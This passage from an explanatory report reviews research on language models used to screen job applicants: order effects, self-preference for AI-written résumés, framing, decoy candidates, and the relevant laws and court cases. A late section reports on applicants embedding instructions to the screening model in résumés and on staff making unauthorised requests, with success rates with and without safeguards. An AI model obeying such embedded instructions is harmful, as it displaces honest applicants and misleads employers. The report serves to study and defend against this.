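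Such a duty would fit an agent that recommends a more expensive flight because its owner earns a commission. It fits less well when an outside seller steers the agent. No one who built or ran GPT-4o gained when it accepted a higher price for the headphones that nine in ten buyers keep. Only a duty of care requiring developers to look for such effects and correct them would cover that case.

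## Hiring screens that choose among candidates

Employers also use language models to choose from lists of job applicants. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) describes hiring through an agency. The company sends a job description, the agency picks people from its pool and forwards their résumés, and the company decides whom to interview. A model can make either choice.

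In hiring, the agency or the software that collects applications plays the role of the shopping platform, because it decides which applicants reach the list and in what order. That order often has nothing to do with merit, since it may follow the alphabet or the date of application. Applicants write their own descriptions, as sellers do.

Discrimination law protects job applicants but not products. A shopping agent's mistake costs its user a few dollars, but a screening model's mistake also harms the applicant it rejects, who is not its user and rarely learns what went wrong. Applicants also have less control than sellers over which options the model compares. One candle store could fill all 20 search results, but an applicant normally gets one place on the list and doesn't know who has the others.

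### The candidate listed first

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026; first circulated in 2025) is the largest test of candidate order. Rozado gave 22 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Each model saw each pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. The test covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions each, and produced about 30,700 usable decisions.

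The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time and the second 36.5%. The preference for first place was significant in 21 of the 22 models. The exception, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured second place. Language models wrote all the CVs, and the two in each pair were about equally strong, so the figures apply to close contests, which Rozado argues often occur in final shortlists.

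Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that the position a model favours depends on how good the candidates are. They had three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) compare résumés of similar quality in every order. The models tended to pick the first résumé when the candidates were strong and a later one when they were weak. With three weak candidates, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku tended to favour the middle one.

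Order also outweighed gender. GPT-4o mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 93.6% of the time when both candidates had the same gender and 92.8% of the time when their genders differed. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 89.2% to 72.3%, so gender had more influence on its choices. Yin and colleagues chose résumés that were hard for the models to tell apart, so these rates are higher than they would be for ordinary applications.

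Newer tests also find order effects. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, audited four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found that swapping the order of a pair significantly changed which résumé the model selected. They found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste. They also cite a preregistered 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the effects of order preferences and ties were as large as the demographic effects the auditors set out to measure.

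### When order overrules the model's own preference

In shopping, order mostly broke ties. Yin and colleagues show how it can also override a preference. Suppose a model values candidate A at 5 and candidate B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whoever is listed first. If its answers involve no randomness, it always picks the first candidate, which looks like a tie even though the model values B more.

To reveal such a preference, they raised the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In their example, the randomness raises or lowers the first candidate's score by up to 0.4. The model picks A 62.5% of the time when A is first, but picks B 87.5% of the time when B is first. Over both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time.

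They then did this with real comparisons. When they allowed some randomness, the model chose one résumé in a pair 1.5 times as often as the other. A single comparison with no randomness could have rejected the better candidate just for being listed second. Averaging over orders, which helped shopping agents, also helps here, but Yin and colleagues warn that it doesn't fully remove the distortion.

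### Scoring candidates one at a time

A screening system can avoid order effects between candidates by having the model assess each one separately. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) uses this design, in which a model scores each résumé against a checklist for the occupation and a program then compares the scores.

Rating each CV alone may also reduce gender bias. In Rozado's paired comparisons, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they rated the same CVs alone on a scale of 1 to 10, women scored only negligibly higher on average, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any single model.

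A model that scores candidates separately may give a 7 to both a candidate and a slightly better one, because it never sees them together. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, calls such scores poorly calibrated across candidates. Du and Liu add that the model has to reread the job posting for every applicant. They instead train a model to rank a whole list, and they change how it tracks positions in the text so that order matters less. They also try to correct for a preference for particular labels, since a model ranking long résumés has to answer with labels. Rozado found that models slightly preferred "Candidate A" to "Candidate B", choosing it 52.3% of the time.

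Another option is to let the model decline to choose. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses prompts that tell the model to abstain if two candidates are equally qualified. The review of recruitment systems similarly recommends that the system ask for a missing fact, show a tie or leave the decision to a person when the evidence doesn't separate the candidates. A recruiter who sees a tie can at least break it knowingly, instead of having the order of the candidates decide it unnoticed.

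### Résumés written by a language model

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés, and a screening model may prefer text like its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this on 2,245 résumés that people wrote before such tools were common. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. The same model then picked the stronger of the original and its own version, shown in random order. Both described the same person, so only the writing differed.

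After adjusting for measurable differences in writing quality, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models preferred their own summaries to human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. Each figure is the gap between the probabilities of choosing the two summaries, so GPT-4o's 82 points means it would pick its own about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B also kept choosing their own summaries when human judges preferred the person's version. However, models did not always prefer their own writing to another model's, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

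Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool held ten résumés competing for four interviews, five with summaries written by humans and five with summaries written by the screening model. Applicants who had used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. Every résumé in the pool had a counterpart that differed only in its summary. This probably exaggerates the effect, because real applicants differ in many other ways.

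The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the other, they added two very small Llama models and took a majority vote. The table shows the remaining preference in percentage points. The last row is calculated by assuming that the two extra models voted at random.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
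| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Told to ignore the source | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |
| Vote with two coin tosses | 41 | 40 | 36 |

If the panel's other two votes were random, they would overrule the main model a quarter of the time and halve any preference it has. Most of the improvement from the vote could come from this noise, which would also make the panel worse at recognising the better candidate. An employer should therefore check the panel's accuracy before adopting it.

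*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling et al., 2026) tested newer models in a more realistic setting. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letter, the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained 0.45 points on average, and the least favoured, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 0.53. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain was 0.12. By comparison, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderate ones on their CVs alone.

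Applicants could still lose an interview because of the writing tool they chose. Pagan and colleagues gave strong candidates letters from one model and moderate candidates letters from another. In the worst pairing, this mismatch caused about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates to rank below weaker ones. Every scoring model gave lower scores to letters from the two models that an applicant could run for free on a laptop, so the penalty would tend to fall on people who can't pay for a better tool.

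Employers would need to test a model with the same documents that their applicants submit, because its sensitivity to the writing tool can depend on those documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most sensitive model when given only letters and the least sensitive when also given CVs. With CVs, DeepSeek V3.2 was the most sensitive.

Pagan and colleagues also cite research on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, which found that widespread AI writing made applications less informative and led to employers hiring high-ability workers 19% less often. This harm doesn't depend on the screening model preferring any particular writing tool.

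### How the employer asks the question

An employer can also influence the result by how it words the question. Buecheler and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Echterhoff and colleagues in which GPT-4 made admission decisions about invented college applicants. It admitted 78.0% of them when the prompt asked about rejecting candidates and 37.5% when it asked about admitting them. One possible explanation is that the model tends to answer "no."

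Applicants can frame facts too. In *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios*, Goel (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the profiles of 50 software-engineering graduates. The model accepted 33 when the profiles described class rank as "higher than" some percentage of the class, and 21 when they described the same rank as "lower than" the remaining percentage. All 12 graduates whose results changed were accepted with the first wording and rejected with the second. This is weak evidence, because the study appeared in a high-school research journal and used one model, with one answer per prompt.

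GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini are old models. The closest evidence on a newer one comes from shopping, where the "keep" wording offset a 7.6% price premium in Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices. Framing can therefore still affect a newer model's choices, but the size of the admissions effect is a poor guide to current models.

### Decoy candidates

Researchers have tested decoys, which are clearly worse than one rival but not the other, on models that choose among candidates. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs. For the nursing job, the candidates had these years of experience:

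| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C, the decoy | 2 | 5 |

The prompt described the two skills as equally important, so A and B were equally qualified. C had less experience than A in both skills but more than B in patient care. The researchers asked each model to choose a candidate with and without C as an option, and averaged the results over every order of the candidates.

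Adding C made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose A for all six jobs, and GPT-4 more likely to do so for all but mechanical engineer. GPT-4 also showed the effect for that job when the researchers gave C the same degree as A. Requiring A's own share to rise is a stricter test than comparing A with B. Adding a candidate who was worse than both A and B made little difference.

The researchers explained the decoy effect to the models, with an example and advice on avoiding it, but this warning had no significant effect across the six jobs. With GPT-4, it reduced the bias for some jobs, including house cleaner, and slightly increased it for others. Irrelevant details such as gender could also matter. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when both were the same gender.

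The candidates were described by little more than two numbers, the kind of setting where decoys work best on people, and the models date from 2023. No published test seems to have repeated the experiment with full résumés or newer models. The nearest recent evidence, from the text-sorting tests by Rajput and colleagues, points the other way, but the labels added there weren't true decoys.

An agency could use this effect without writing anything false. Suppose it earns more if the hospital hires nurse A. It could send A, B and a third real nurse whose experience resembles A's but is slightly weaker. The hospital would see a normal shortlist of three. Valkanova and Yordanov also point out that applicants have an incentive to submit a second, weaker CV under a false identity, which would be fraud.

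Decoys can also get onto a list by accident. If a database holds both a nurse's current CV and one from a year ago, the old one is worse in every respect, though only slightly in most. A search that retrieves as many matches as possible may return both.

Merging duplicate records would remove the old CV but not the agency's weaker nurse. To detect the nurse's effect, an employer could rerun the comparison, leaving out one candidate at a time, and check whether the order of the others changes. Scoring each résumé separately would keep one candidate from affecting the comparison between two others. No published study seems to have tested either method against decoy candidates.

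### Applicants who address the model

Some applicants put instructions to the screening model in their résumés, hoping it will follow them instead of judging their qualifications. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, requests in the body of a résumé succeeded about 96% of the time when the system had no safeguards. The success rate fell below 6% once the system separated the résumé text from its own instructions and stated who was allowed to change the rules.

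By contrast, the hidden note in the fake-deal experiment almost never worked on shopping agents. The models and the ways of presenting the text differ, so the gap doesn't show that hiring models are easier to manipulate. But with results this varied, an employer shouldn't assume its model will ignore such text. Even a 6% success rate would let through about three of every 50 applicants who tried it, each possibly displacing someone who followed the rules.

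Some requests to bend a rule are legitimate, so a screening system can't refuse them all. A human-resources administrator, unlike an ordinary recruiter, may have the authority to waive a degree requirement. Without safeguards, the models in the audit obeyed unauthorised requests from staff about 65% of the time, compared with 1% once the system told them what the user was permitted to do.

Roy and colleagues found that manipulation could also make the model's stated reasons inconsistent with its decision or with its assessment of the candidate's qualifications, sometimes without changing the decision, so checking only the final decision can miss it. A rejected applicant who asks for an explanation could get one that doesn't match the résumé.

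### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its developers must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Employers must tell applicants that they are using it, and anyone significantly affected by its decisions can ask for an explanation. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the start date depends on which version of the Act is in force.

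New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It requires employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates to have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. For sex and for race or ethnicity, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, but US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

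Whether a tool meets the 0.8 threshold can depend on whether the model compares candidates or scores them individually. In Rozado's paired comparisons, the ratio for men was 43.1 / 56.9 = 0.76, below the threshold. When the same models scored CVs one at a time, the gap between men and women almost disappeared.

Such an audit can also miss order effects completely. If the order is random, a model that favours the first candidate harms every group equally, so the ratio stays at 1. If the order is linked to a group, the ratio moves away from 1. Suppose members of one group come second in four out of five comparisons with equally good members of another, and the model picks the first candidate 63.5% of the time. The group listed second more often would then win 0.2 × 63.5 + 0.8 × 36.5 = 41.9% of comparisons, for a ratio of 0.72, even if neither the model nor the list used race or sex.

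The main US court case is *Mobley v. Workday*, against one of the largest suppliers of hiring software. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025, the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. The rulings did not decide whether the software discriminates, but they mean that a supplier, as well as the employer, may be liable for discrimination by its screening tool.

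Discrimination law gives little help to someone who lost a job only because their résumé came second in a model's input. They would have to show that the order worked against a protected group, which is impossible if the order was random. The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements fit this problem better, because a system that changes its choice when two résumés swap places is unreliable regardless of who the applicants are.
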